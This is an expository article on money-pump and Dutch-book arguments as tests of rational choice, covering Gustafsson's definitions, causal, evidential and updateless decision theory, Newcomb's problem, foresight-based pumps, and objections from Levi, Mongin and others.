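# Money pumps as a test of decision theories

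## What a money pump is, and the three decision theories it is used to test

A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent, acting on its own preferences, to pay for something it could have kept for free. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to test accounts of rational choice. If an agent follows an account perfectly and knows in advance what the offers will be, but still gives away money for nothing, the account looks mistaken. Money pumps were first used to test the structure of preferences. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can charge it for every swap around the cycle. Later authors have used the same method to test decision theories, which are general rules for choosing on the basis of an agent's beliefs and preferences.

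*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) retells the first example, which Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published in 1955. A candidate holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The dean could also offer an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because the better title outweighs $500, but also prefers C to A, because $1,000 outweighs the title. The dean wants $20 for each swap.

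| Trade | Candidate gives up | Candidate receives | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $20 |
| 2 | C | B | $40 |
| 3 | B | A | $60 |

The candidate now has the contract they walked in with and $60 less, and the dean can reach for contract C again.

### Gustafsson's definition

Gustafsson's Principle of Unexploitability states the idea as a requirement of rationality with four clauses. X is what the agent has if it refuses everything, and X− is what it ends up with. A rational agent does not follow the plan that leads to X− when all of the following hold.

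(i) X− is a souring of X, meaning that it is the same as X except that it is certainly worse in some way the agent cares about. Contract A less $60 is a souring of contract A, but contract B is not, because it also differs from A in title and salary.

(ii) The agent prefers X to X−. Someone who does not care about having more money does nothing irrational by giving it away, so a pump against that person would have to take something else that they value.

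(iii) From the start, the agent has two available plans, meaning plans it could carry out intentionally. One leads to X and is the only available plan that amounts to turning down every offer. The other leads to X−.

(iv) The agent knows the whole decision problem in advance: which offers will come, in what order and on what terms.

The walk-away condition in (iii) matters more than it may seem. Suppose an agent starts with A and ends up with B minus a fee. It could perhaps have gotten B another way without the fee, but the exploiter had to give up B to collect the fee, and the agent may prefer what it has now to A. Gustafsson counts a case as a money pump only if the exploiter gains without giving anything up.

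As told, the dean's scheme fails clause (iv). The candidate hears of each swap only when the dean proposes it, and each one taken alone is an improvement worth $20. The story establishes only that people with circular preferences do badly when they cannot foresee later offers, or do not look ahead.

A related rule is that the exploiter may not rely on knowledge the agent lacks. Someone who has seen tomorrow's race results can win money from even a rational bettor, so losing to a better-informed opponent is no sign of irrationality. The rule needs care when a case involves predictions of the agent's own behaviour. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a seller who profits from such predictions. They answer the objection that the seller knows more than the buyer by having an outside predictor fill the boxes and pass them on. The seller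 never looks inside, so both have the same information about the contents.

### Looking ahead

Once the agent knows all the offers, it can plan. Such a problem is usually drawn as a decision tree, in which squares mark the agent's choices, circles mark chance events, and the branches end in outcomes. In backward induction, the agent works through the tree from the end. It predicts what it would do at the last choice, treats that prediction as a fact when it considers the choice before, and continues this way back to the first.

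Suppose the candidate knows the dean's three offers, and that a refusal ends the series. At the third trade the candidate would hold B, having paid $40, and would pay another $20 for A. Accepting the second trade therefore means ending with A less $60, while refusing it means keeping C less $20. The candidate prefers C to A, so they would refuse. That makes the first trade a choice between C less $20 and A for nothing, and the candidate accepts. They pay only once, for a contract they prefer, so this pump fails. Other arrangements of the same contracts work even against a candidate who plans ahead.

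The reasoning uses separability, the principle that what is rational at a choice point depends only on what the agent can still reach from it. At the third trade, the candidate compares B less $40 with A less $60. It no longer matters that A was once free, much as money already spent on a project is no reason to continue it. Gustafsson relies on separability for most of his arguments. The main rival to separability is resolute choice, on which an agent carries out a plan it has adopted even where it would choose otherwise without the plan.

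An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it prefers a plan beforehand but prefers to depart from it when the time comes. The LessWrong forum's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example from behavioural economics. For some people, $100 in one week is as good as $200 in two weeks, yet $100 in a year is much worse than $200 in a year and a week. If the smaller sum is raised to $110, such a person may still prefer to wait for the $200 when both are a year away, but will take the $110 when it is a week away. If they foresee this, they have a reason to pay someone today to hold them to the $200, which they could have had for free by being patient. Many money pumps rely on this kind of inconsistency, even when the agent isn't impatient.

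### The size and the certainty of the loss

One round with the dean costs $60. The loss can grow without limit if the exploiter can repeat the offers and the agent's preferences survive small changes in wealth. Under those conditions, 84 rounds cost the candidate $5,040, more than the full professor's annual salary. The second condition could well fail here, because a candidate who has lost several thousand dollars may stop caring about titles and rank the contracts by pay alone. The preferences would then no longer be circular, and the trading would stop at C. A large loss is also possible without repetition. Gustafsson constructs a single foreseen series in which an agent with circular preferences pays over $1,000,000 at the first step, provided that its preferences stay the same when all its outcomes improve by the same small amount, such as a penny. He puts little weight on the sum, however,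 because he thinks any payment for something the agent could have kept for free is enough for the argument.

How certain the loss is matters more. The candidate's $60 is a sure loss, one that occurs in every state of the world. Someone who pays $6 for a coin toss that returns $10 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected loss of $1, because they are equally likely to gain $4 or lose $6. An agent has a forgone gain if it ends with less than another agent did, without having lost any money. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider sure losses the more convincing evidence in disputes between decision theories, because the theories disagree about how to calculate an expectation. A claim that an agent has an expected loss may therefore depend on the critic's method of calculation, while a sure loss is a loss under any method.

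A money pump is forcing if the agent's preferences require every step of the losing path. It is merely permitting if they allow every step but also allow an alternative at one or more of them. Gustafsson regards pumps that do not force as poor exploitation schemes, since the agent might stop halfway and keep a good trade. They are also weaker evidence of irrationality, because a defender can say that the agent need only choose the harmless option whenever both are allowed.

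### Dutch books

A Dutch book, a close relative of the money pump in probability theory, is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money however the world turns out. In an example from a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement on the subject, an agent believes both a statement and its negation to degree 0.51. A ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true is worth 51 cents to this agent, and so is a ticket that pays $1 if it is false. A bookmaker sells the agent both for $1.02. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent loses two cents whatever happens.

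The fault is that the degrees of belief add up to more than 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, whenever an agent's betting prices violate the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a net loss to one side. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse, that no such set exists when the prices obey the axioms, given suitable limits on the kinds and number of bets. The converse is needed because there would be little point in obeying the axioms if agents who did so were just as exposed to a guaranteed loss.

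Gustafsson treats Dutch-book arguments as the money-pump arguments that concern degrees of belief. They fit his clauses well. An agent that knows both bets and can refuse them has a walk-away plan worth $0, but it ends up two cents below that. At 51 cents, though, each ticket is only a fair deal, which the agent may take or leave. To make the book forcing, the bookmaker can drop the price to 50.5 cents. The agent then values each ticket at half a cent more than its price, so it buys both, paying $1.01 for a certain dollar.

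One objection is that the bets can also run the other way. If the bookmaker *buys* the two tickets from the agent at 51 cents each, the agent collects $1.02 and pays out $1. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book", and asks why the chance of a sure loss should count against the agent's beliefs when the chance of a sure gain does not count in their favour. His own repair is to let agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. An agent with orderly beliefs, 0.50 and 0.50, will then buy both tickets at 49 cents each and make two cents for certain. Sure gains are therefore open to everyone, but only agents with disorderly beliefs are exposed to a sure loss.

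### Three decision theories

Circular preferences and degrees of belief that sum to 1.02 are faults an agent can have whatever its decision theory. The theories assume orderly preferences and beliefs, and differ over which probabilities to use when evaluating an act.

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. There are several formulations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives one that David Lewis published in 1981:

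EU(A) = Σ P(K) × u(K & A)

Each K is one way the things the agent cares about might depend causally on what it does now, P(K) is the agent's probability for that K, and u is the value of the result. P(K) is not conditional on the act A, so choosing a different act changes what happens within each K but not the weight K gets.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act on whose performance the expected value of the world is highest:

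EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(S & A)

S runs over the possible states of the world, and P(S | A) is the probability of S given that the agent does A. Here the weights depend on the act, even where the act is only a sign of the state and has no influence on it. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe evidential and causal reasoning as two different operations. An evidential reasoner conditions on "the agent does A" and accepts everything that this makes likely, including facts about the past. A causal reasoner takes a diagram of causes and effects, cuts the links that lead into the act, sets the act to A and traces only its downstream effects.

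Updateless decision theory (UDT) is younger and less settled. Wei Dai proposed it in a LessWrong post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which the *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August 2009 and which does not yet use the name. The agent chooses a policy, a rule that says what to do after each possible observation. It picks the policy that is best by the beliefs it held before any observation, and then acts on it. In the same notation:

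V(π) = Σ P₀(w | π) × u(w)

Here π is a policy, w is a complete course of events, and P₀ is the agent's beliefs before it observes anything. A puzzle from LessWrong shows why whole policies matter. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and they pay nothing if the two choices differ. Of the four possible policies, always choosing $20 yields $20, always choosing $10 yields $10, and the two that vary with the coin yield nothing. An agent that compares all four policies always chooses $20. Wei Dai's earliest version of the theory chose each action separately, so an agent following it could settle on $10 if it expected its counterpart to do the same.

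The theory has an agent compare policies while setting its observation aside, and setting the observation aside is what changes its behaviour. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) argues for the word "updatelessness" over "policy selection", on the grounds that an agent that chooses a policy after taking its observation into account will hardly ever behave differently from one that chooses an act.

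### Newcomb's problem

The standard case for telling these theories apart is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

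| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

For CDT, let q be the agent's probability that the million is there. The choice cannot affect a forecast made earlier, so q is the same for both acts. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000q and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more for any value of q, so a causal decision theorist takes both.

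EDT treats the choice as evidence about the forecast. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, a figure that also appears in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box. According to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), EDT recommends this when the probability of a two-box forecast is higher given two-boxing than given one-boxing, by more than the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger. That ratio is 0.001 here, so a predictor equally good at spotting both kinds of agent need only be right more than 50.05% of the time. The formula assumes that the agent gives both acts a nonzero probability, because an agent already certain to take both boxes has no defined probability conditional on taking one.

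UDT gives the same answer as EDT here. The agent sees no evidence about the forecast before choosing, so it has only two policies to compare. If its prior beliefs link its policy to the forecast with 99% reliability, the policies have expected values of $990,000 and $11,000. The two theories can differ only when the agent learns something before choosing.

Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem for over fifty years without agreement. One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves a millionaire. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a set of lecture notes, reports the causalist reply. People who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying a business-class ticket does not make anyone rich. Similarly, the successful one-boxers had a choice between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000, while the two-boxers had a choice between $1,000 and nothing.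 A friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both boxes, whatever was in it.

Whoever is right about that, the two-boxer has not fallen for a money pump. They pay nothing and leave with at least $1,000, whereas walking away would have left them with $0. Their outcome is no worse than what they could have kept, so clause (i) fails. At most, they have forgone a gain. Nor can the organiser create a pump by charging admission. As Oesterheld and Conitzer observe, a causal decision theorist may realise that the opaque box will be empty, and will then pay no more than $1,000 to play. Paying beforehand to commit oneself to one box is a separate case. They add that no theory can earn the most in every problem, because one can always imagine a problem that rewards people simply for using a rival theory. Such a problem does not produce a voluntary loss, in which an agent gives up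 money it could have kept by walking away.

A causalist could make the same charge against the one-boxer. In each column of the table, the one-boxer ends with exactly $1,000 less than they would have had by taking both boxes, and a certain shortfall of $1,000 looks much like a souring. The evidentialist will answer that the two prospects differ in far more than $1,000, since the million is 99% likely given one-boxing and 1% likely given two-boxing. The two sides can therefore disagree about which outcomes count as "the same except for a fee". Newcomb's problem alone will not settle that disagreement, so a useful test case needs a fee that both sides recognise as a fee.

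### From one possible case to a general verdict

Nobody has met Newcomb's predictor, and few people will ever be offered the dean's three contracts. Gustafsson uses the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability to explain why a loss in such a situation should count against someone who is never in it. According to this principle, if a combination of preferences forces an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, then that combination is irrational in every situation. The idea is that there is no rational luck, so two candidates with the same circular preferences are equally rational or irrational, even if only one of them meets the dean. On this view, the lost $60 is a symptom of irrational preferences. Gustafsson does not claim that circular preferences are likely to cost anyone money, or that orderly ones are useful.

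Many philosophers are not persuaded by these arguments. According to the encyclopedia's entry on Dutch books, an agent who expects never to meet a clever bookmaker, or who will simply refuse to bet, has no obvious reason to worry about what a bookmaker could do. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) goes further and rejects both Dutch book and money pump arguments because they try to judge an attitude by the choices it leads to. Oesterheld and Conitzer give a more practical argument on the other side. If followers of a theory will willingly give money to whoever sets up the right situation, other people have an incentive to set it up, so the fact that it is rare is less reassuring.

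Gustafsson's premise covers only preferences that *force* a violation in some *possible* situation. A pump that merely permits a violation therefore needs further argument, and a defender of the preferences can answer a pump by showing that the situation could not arise, for instance because nobody could predict the agent well enough. The premise is also about preferences, and a follower of CDT, EDT or UDT may have perfectly orderly ones, such as always preferring more money to less. Using a pump against a decision theory requires a parallel premise that a theory is mistaken in general if following it would force an otherwise rational agent, in some possible situation, to pay for what it could have kept. This is a natural extension of Gustafsson's idea, but it has to be defended separately because it locates the mistake in the rule for choosing rather than in what the agent wants.

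## Circular preferences and an agent who foresees the trades

Circular preferences are the oldest target of money-pump arguments, and ordinary ways of judging can produce them. Gustafsson describes someone who likes sweet coffee but wants to cut down on sugar. They cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, so in each pair they prefer the cup with less sugar. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, so they prefer three to one. Preferences can also be circular when someone compares options on three criteria and prefers whichever option wins on at least two.

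The professorship candidate of 1955 is in this position, preferring A (the full professorship) to B (the associate post), B to C (the assistant post) and C to A. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes may not have meant this as a story of exploitation. Gustafsson has defended a reading on which they only wanted to show that the candidate would regret any choice among the three. Edwards, Lindman and Phillips introduced the term "money pump" ten years later.

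### What foresight achieves

A candidate who judges each of the dean's offers as if it were the last accepts all three swaps (C for A, B for C, then A for B), paying $20 each time, and ends up holding A again with $60 less. A candidate who uses backward induction stops after the first swap, having paid $20 for a contract they like better than A. Both results assume that the fees are never large enough to reverse a preference.

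Rabinowicz shows in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books* that this protection holds for circles of any size and for any number of rounds, as long as a refusal ends the series. The agent correctly foresees where the trading will stop and accepts the first offer only if it prefers that end point to what it holds now, so it cannot finish with something it likes less.

Planning ahead helps only if the plan accounts for one's own later choices. Suppose the candidate surveys the four possible results and rules out only A less $60, because A for free beats both A less $60 and everything that A less $60 beats. They plan to swap twice and finish with B. Once they hold B, A for free is out of reach. They prefer A to B even after paying another $20, so they make the third swap too. Gustafsson calls this approach naive choice, and it costs the candidate $60, the same as taking each offer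 separately.

### When the dean repeats a refused offer

The candidate escapes only because a refusal ends the trading. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) removes this escape by making the exploiter persistent. There are three rounds, and if the candidate refuses an offer, the dean repeats it in the next round. The candidate's final outcome then depends only on how many offers they accept.

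| Offers accepted | Candidate ends with |
|---|---|
| 0 | A |
| 1 | C less $20 |
| 2 | B less $40 |
| 3 | A less $60 |

In the third round the candidate accepts whatever the dean offers, because each swap is an improvement and nothing comes after it.

In the second round, a candidate accepts the swap whether or not they accepted in the first. A candidate who accepted in round one now holds C. Accepting again leads to three swaps in total and refusing leads to two, so they are choosing between A less $60 and B less $40, and they choose A. A candidate who refused in round one still holds A. Accepting now leads to two swaps in total and refusing leads to one, so they are choosing between B less $40 and C less $20, and they choose B.

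The candidate will therefore accept in rounds two and three regardless of what they do in round one. The first offer is then a choice between ending with A less $60 and ending with B less $40, and they accept it. The dean takes $60 from the candidate even though the candidate foresaw every trade. Rabinowicz proves the same result for any number of options and any number of full rounds, provided the fees never reverse a preference.

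The weak point is the candidate's prediction of their own behaviour after a mistake. If accepting is the rational choice in round one, a candidate who reaches round two still holding A has already acted irrationally, and so would have some reason to doubt that they will choose well from there on. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, add that an outside observer could share this doubt, since irrational acts might become a bad habit.

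Gustafsson shows how such doubts can stop the pump. Suppose the candidate expects that, if they accept the first offer, they will foolishly refuse the next two and end up with C less $20. If they refuse the first offer, they expect to choose sensibly and reach B less $40. They prefer the second outcome, so they refuse the first offer. Accepting it would therefore be irrational, so the foolish refusals would occur only after an irrational act. The candidate's expectations are consistent, and nothing in the pump rules them out. They end up with B less $40, which they like less than A, but the dean had to give up contract B to get the money.

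Rabinowicz has a partial answer. In a short series of offers, an agent that starts with a firm belief in its own rationality can explain away a slip as an isolated mistake. That is believable for three offers, but it only describes what a confident agent could think. A forcing pump also requires that the agent would be irrational to lose confidence after a mistake, which Gustafsson finds implausible.

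### Paying at the first offer

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid the difficulty by reversing the offers. In their Upfront Money Pump, the candidate starts with A and the dean makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as the candidate accepts one.

1. Pay $20 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B, at no charge.
3. Swap A for C, at no charge.

A candidate who refuses all three keeps A for nothing.

The candidate would take C at the third offer, because they prefer it to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B now and C later, and they would take B. The first offer is then a choice between A minus $20 and B. They prefer A even at that price, so they pay the dean $20 and receive nothing in return.

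Taken alone, the first offer would only lose the candidate money. They accept it only because they foresee that they would accept the next two, so in effect they pay the dean not to make those offers. Someone who preferred A to B, B to C, and A to C would refuse C at the third offer and B at the second, and so would have no reason to pay at the first.

Every choice that backward induction recommends here ends the series. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can therefore defend the result without assuming anything about how people behave after a mistake. They assume only that, at any point the candidate could reach by rational choices, the candidate is still rational and still expects to be rational at later points of the same kind. The proof works by contradiction:

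- Suppose that refusing the first offer is rational. The candidate is then still rational when the second offer comes.
- Suppose that refusing the second offer is rational too. The candidate would then expect to take C at the third. But they prefer B to C, so refusing B was not rational after all.
- The candidate would therefore take B at the second offer. In that case, refusing the first offer meant getting B when they could have had A less $20, which they prefer. So refusing the first offer was not rational either.

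The two authors argue that accepting is obviously rational for someone who expects to end up with B otherwise, and the candidate may well expect that. They are replying to the possible objection that accepting is irrational too, which would leave the candidate with no rational choice.

No similar proof works for the repeated offers. Accepting the first one does not end the series, so to show that refusing it is irrational, one has to know what the candidate would do after accepting. Some philosophers have tried to do without backward induction. *A Deluxe Money Pump*, for example, answers the appeal to foresight by modifying the series of trades and applying dominance reasoning, which picks an option that is better however things turn out. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz mention two approaches of this kind, by John Cantwell and Tom Dougherty, and find neither quite satisfactory.

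An older series of offers by Rabinowicz resembles the Upfront Money Pump but takes nothing from the agent. The candidate holds A. The dean offers B for it, then C for B, then A plus $20 for C, and a refusal ends the trading. The candidate would refuse the last swap, because they prefer C even to A plus $20. Foreseeing this, they would keep B at the second offer, so they keep A at the first. Had they accepted every offer, they would have had A and an extra $20. Gustafsson does not count forgoing this gain as a sign of irrationality, because endless series of offers can force the same result on agents with orderly preferences. The Upfront Money Pump drops the final bonus and charges the agent at the start instead.

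### A larger bill and a longer circle

The upfront method works for a circle of any length. The dean first asks to be paid to go away and, if refused, offers the second option on the circle, then the third, and so on to the last.

The pump also works for large sums. Suppose the candidate will always pay a cent more for the better of two neighbouring contracts, however much they cost. The dean then announces the following series, which again stops at the first acceptance.

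| Position in the series | Offer |
|---|---|
| First | A less $1,000,000.02 |
| Second | B less $1,000,000.01 |
| Third | C less $1,000,000.00 |
| Fourth | A less $999,999.99 |
| … | … |
| Third from last | A less $0.03 |
| Second from last | B less $0.02 |
| Last | C less $0.01 |

The candidate would accept the last offer, since they would pay a cent to have C rather than A. They would accept the one before it, since B is worth a cent more to them than C, and the one before that, since A is worth a cent more than B. The same reasoning applies to every earlier offer, back to the first of the 100,000,002. So the candidate accepts the first one and pays $1,000,000.02 for a contract they could have kept for free.

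A new professor earning $5,000 a year doesn't have a million dollars, and probably wouldn't rank job titles the same way when facing a debt that large. A money pump can extract money only as long as the agent's preferences stay the same, so the $20 version requires them to stay the same through $20 of losses.

### An agent that refuses to head for bad results

A defender of circular preferences might add a rule of prudence that Gustafsson calls self-regulation. Under this rule, the candidate avoids, where possible, any step that could lead to a result they would never pick from the full list of possible results. A minus $20 is such a result, because plain A is on the same list. So the candidate refuses the first offer and the dean gets nothing.

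Gustafsson's main reply is that the proof by contradiction still stands. Given the candidate's preferences, refusing leads by rational steps to B, and they would rather have A less $20. He also describes a pump that the rule cannot block. With the dean's contracts, it could start with the candidate holding a lottery ticket that gives an equal chance of A, B and C. The dean first offers to leave them alone for $20. If they refuse, the dean waits for the draw and then offers a swap for $40 that would give them C if they drew A, B if they drew C, and A if they drew B.

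The candidate would accept the trade whatever they drew. Refusing at the start therefore gives them an equal chance of each contract with $40 gone, while paying at the start gives them the same chances with only $20 gone, so they pay. The rule does not help, because the candidate has to end up with one of these two results and would never pick either from the full list, where the untouched ticket is better than both.

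### What the argument assumes

Gustafsson sets out the premises of the Upfront Money Pump in full. The table puts them in terms of the dean's offers.

| Premise | In the candidate's case |
|---|---|
| Backward induction, at points that rational choices can reach | The candidate predicts taking C at the third offer and B at the second |
| Separability | At the third offer, only C and A matter |
| Continuity of preference: anyone who prefers X to Y would still prefer X at some small cost | Some fee leaves A better than B |
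| Principle of Unexploitability | It is irrational to pay $20 knowingly for a contract that was free |
| Possibility of the pump | Someone could really make these three offers |
| Principle of Preferential Invulnerability | Preferences that force an irrational payment in one possible case are irrational everywhere |

Gustafsson also stipulates that the candidate's preferences stay the same throughout, and that at every point the candidate could intentionally follow any of the remaining plans. Several of the objections below concern the second stipulation or separability.

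### Circles that contain indifference

So far the candidate has had a definite preference at each step of the circle. In a milder case, the candidate is indifferent at some steps. Suppose the coffee drinker cares only about taste and is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefers three lumps to one. Transitivity requires that someone who finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, also finds X at least as good as Z. The coffee drinker violates it by finding one lump as good as two, and two as good as three, but one worse than three.

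The Upfront Money Pump doesn't work on this drinker directly, because at two of the steps they don't mind which cup they get. One way to repair it is to use sourings to break the ties. Suppose the drinker would pay up to 10 cents for three lumps instead of one. They start with a free cup with one lump, and the seller makes these offers in turn:

1. Keep the one-lump cup and pay 1 cent.
2. Take a two-lump cup and pay 3 cents.
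3. Take a three-lump cup and pay 6 cents.

At the third offer they would pay the 6 cents, since three lumps are worth 10 cents more to them than one. At the second they would take two lumps, which taste the same to them as three and are 3 cents cheaper. At the first they take one lump, which tastes the same to them as two and is 2 cents cheaper, so they pay a cent for the cup they already had.

This version assumes that if an agent is indifferent between two things, adding even a small cost to one makes the agent prefer the other. That assumption is a special case of transitivity, so using it to argue for transitivity looks circular. It also has apparent counterexamples, such as someone who is indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston and would still be indifferent if the Boston trip cost a dollar. Gustafsson answers that when indifference persists despite small costs, it behaves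 like an inability to rank the two trips, and that a money pump for options an agent cannot rank will exploit it.

His second method avoids the assumption by offering gambles over the three cups. A wheel stops on red, blue or green, and the colour determines how many lumps the drinker gets.

| Gamble | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |
| G2 | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
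| G3 | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |

On red, G1 gives three lumps and G2 gives one, so G1 is better. On blue and green, the drinker is indifferent between them. Since G1 is never worse than G2 and sometimes better, the drinker should prefer it. By the same reasoning, they should prefer G2 to G3 because of green, and G3 to G1 because of blue. These strict preferences form a circle, so the Upfront Money Pump applies. The traveller who is indifferent between Austin and a slightly more expensive Boston is not a problem for the principle used here.

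Gustafsson extends both methods to circles of any length that contain at least one strict preference, without assuming that the agent can rank every pair of options.

Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, finds two limits to the method of gambles, which Gustafsson first published in 2010. One is that the dominance principle requires the agent to think each colour has some chance of coming up, and the person setting the puzzle cannot dictate what the agent believes. If the drinker is sure the wheel will never stop on red, they no longer have a reason to prefer G1 to G2, and their strict preferences no longer form a circle.

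The other limit is that people may value the same things differently in different events. Mongin's example is a climber who is choosing among peaks of 4,810, 4,633 and 4,061 metres and does not know how fit they will be in a year. All three climbs will be equally dull if the climber is in excellent shape, and equally horrible if they are in poor shape. If the climber is moderately fit, they will care which peak they climb, but will notice only large differences in height. Gambles that depend on the climber's fitness produce just one strict preference, which is not enough for a circle. Mongin denies that a coloured wheel would solve the problem, because each colour still leaves the fitness open, so the climber has no definite preferences given that colour.

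The first limit holds, but only for agents who distrust the wheel. The second is less convincing, because the climber was supposed to have preferences among the peaks today, while still unsure of their own fitness. If they can have those preferences before the wheel turns, it is hard to see why they should lose them on learning that it stopped on red. Gustafsson's later definition of a gamble also allows the prizes themselves to be uncertain.

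### Whether the agent cares about more than the contract

If the candidate enjoys haggling, the $60 they paid over three swaps bought them an entertaining afternoon, and having that afternoon and A less $60 need not be worse for them than having A alone. This would not be a money pump by Gustafsson's definition, because the candidate did not pay for something they could have had for free. The reply has little force against the Upfront Money Pump, where the candidate pays at the first offer and the trading ends.

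The candidate could also say that "A less $20" is an incomplete description of what the dean is selling. The full description is A less $20 *when they could have had A for free*, and they might find that so galling that they would rather have B, in which case they would refuse the first offer. The same reply works against any argument of this type, because no pattern of choices is inconsistent if there are no limits on how finely people may describe their options. Someone who picks A over B on Monday and B over A on Tuesday can say that A on a Tuesday is a different option.

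To limit how finely outcomes can be distinguished, Gustafsson proposes that two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. He then argues that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having been pumped. At the first offer, the candidate already knows that they will not keep A for free, because they would take B at the next step. They have effectively lost that opportunity, so it should not affect their choice between the things they can still get. On his view, the candidate may still want the $20, but may not treat its loss as worse because they might have kept A for free.

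Gustafsson acknowledges a drawback of this reply. A purely formal theory of rationality requires people to be consistent but doesn't restrict what they care about, whereas his rule counts some concerns as irrational. A reader who thinks that people may care about anything, including not being made a fool of, can reject the money pump argument at this point. That reader would then have to give up criticising almost any pattern of choice, so the argument still works against objectors who want to keep some requirements of consistency.

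### Levi's objection that nobody controls their later choices

Isaac Levi raised a different doubt about the repeated-offer pump in a 2002 discussion, which Rabinowicz reports and answers. When a bookmaker offers several bets at once, a person with disorderly beliefs could refuse the whole package in a single act. Instead they accept it and end up worse off than if they had refused, whatever happens. Levi agrees that this is irrational. The candidate, however, receives the offers one after another, and at the first offer cannot settle how they will respond to the others. They "can only predict" what they will do. Refusing everything is therefore never an option, and each time they take the better of the options they have. Levi describes the payment as a tax on circular preferences, and he does not think that being open to a tax makes anyone irrational.

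Levi also argued that deliberation crowds out prediction, meaning roughly that people cannot predict a choice while they are still making up their minds about it. This would not rule out backward induction here, because when the first offer comes, the candidate isn't yet deliberating about the third, and Levi allows them to predict how they will respond to it.

Rabinowicz concedes that the candidate in his original story cannot refuse all the offers in a single act. So he changes the story to one where the candidate could decide on all the offers at the start, but never does, because they take each offer as it comes. They still lose the money. The bookmaker's customer likewise could have considered the whole package, and lost because they considered each bet separately. Rabinowicz argues that if one case reveals irrationality, so does the other.

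He draws a more modest conclusion from both. Deciding everything at once is often burdensome and inconvenient, especially when offers are spread over time, and people who want to decide matters one at a time had better not have circular preferences. Rabinowicz thinks transitivity has a strong claim to be a requirement of rationality, but he would want a separate argument for it.

Gustafsson answers this kind of objection more directly. He agrees that the candidate's first choice is rational, given their preferences, but he is criticising the preferences themselves. The only reason the candidate cannot make sure of keeping A is that they would later choose C over A and B over C. A candidate who preferred A to C would face the same three offers and keep A, with no special power over their future self. Gustafsson seems right that the preferences are at fault, but this doesn't fully answer Levi,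 who can still ask why preferences that cost money must be irrational and not merely expensive. Gustafsson's reply relies on the Principle of Unexploitability, and Levi would want to know why that principle applies to an agent who never had the option of refusing everything.

### What makes a circle exploitable

Circular preferences cost the agent money only if the agent prefers each option to the one before it by enough to pay something for the swap. Gustafsson thinks any strict preference is strong enough for that, but if everything the agent cares about comes in indivisible units, even the smallest possible fee can be too much. The exploiter can then ask the agent to accept a small chance of having to pay the fee. The exploiter will collect only some of the time but still risks nothing.

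The preferences also have to be stable, which in the Upfront Money Pump means that the candidate must expect them not to change. The candidate pays at once, so nobody observes the later choices. Suppose the candidate expects to prefer A to C by the third offer. They then predict keeping A at that offer, so they would also refuse B at the second, and they have no reason to pay at the first. If they are wrong about their future preference, they would refuse to pay the $20, refuse B, and then take C at the third offer.

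Someone must also be able to offer the options against each other. Gustafsson gives the example of a traveller who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. The traveller has the last preference because staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, though not when the only alternative is Rome. No dealer can offer mountaineering in exchange for the second kind of staying at home, because the offer would make it cowardly. Gustafsson's solution is to describe the option by what the traveller has reason to care about, which is being at home without cowardice. If the traveller would still rather go mountaineering, the preferences are circular and a dealer could in principle exploit them. If not, they were never circular.

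Finally, the agent has to treat the past as irrelevant, as separability requires. At the third offer, the candidate takes C because they compare it only with A. A candidate who still gave weight to an earlier decision to refuse every offer would keep A. They would foresee this at the first offer and keep their $20. The dispute over resolute choice is about whether it can be rational to choose in that way.

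## Options an agent cannot rank

The traveller who cannot choose between Austin and Boston, even when the Boston trip costs a dollar, has what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap. An agent is indifferent between two options if it finds each at least as good as the other, and it has a gap if it finds neither at least as good as the other. Completeness, one of the axioms of expected utility theory, allows indifference but not gaps.

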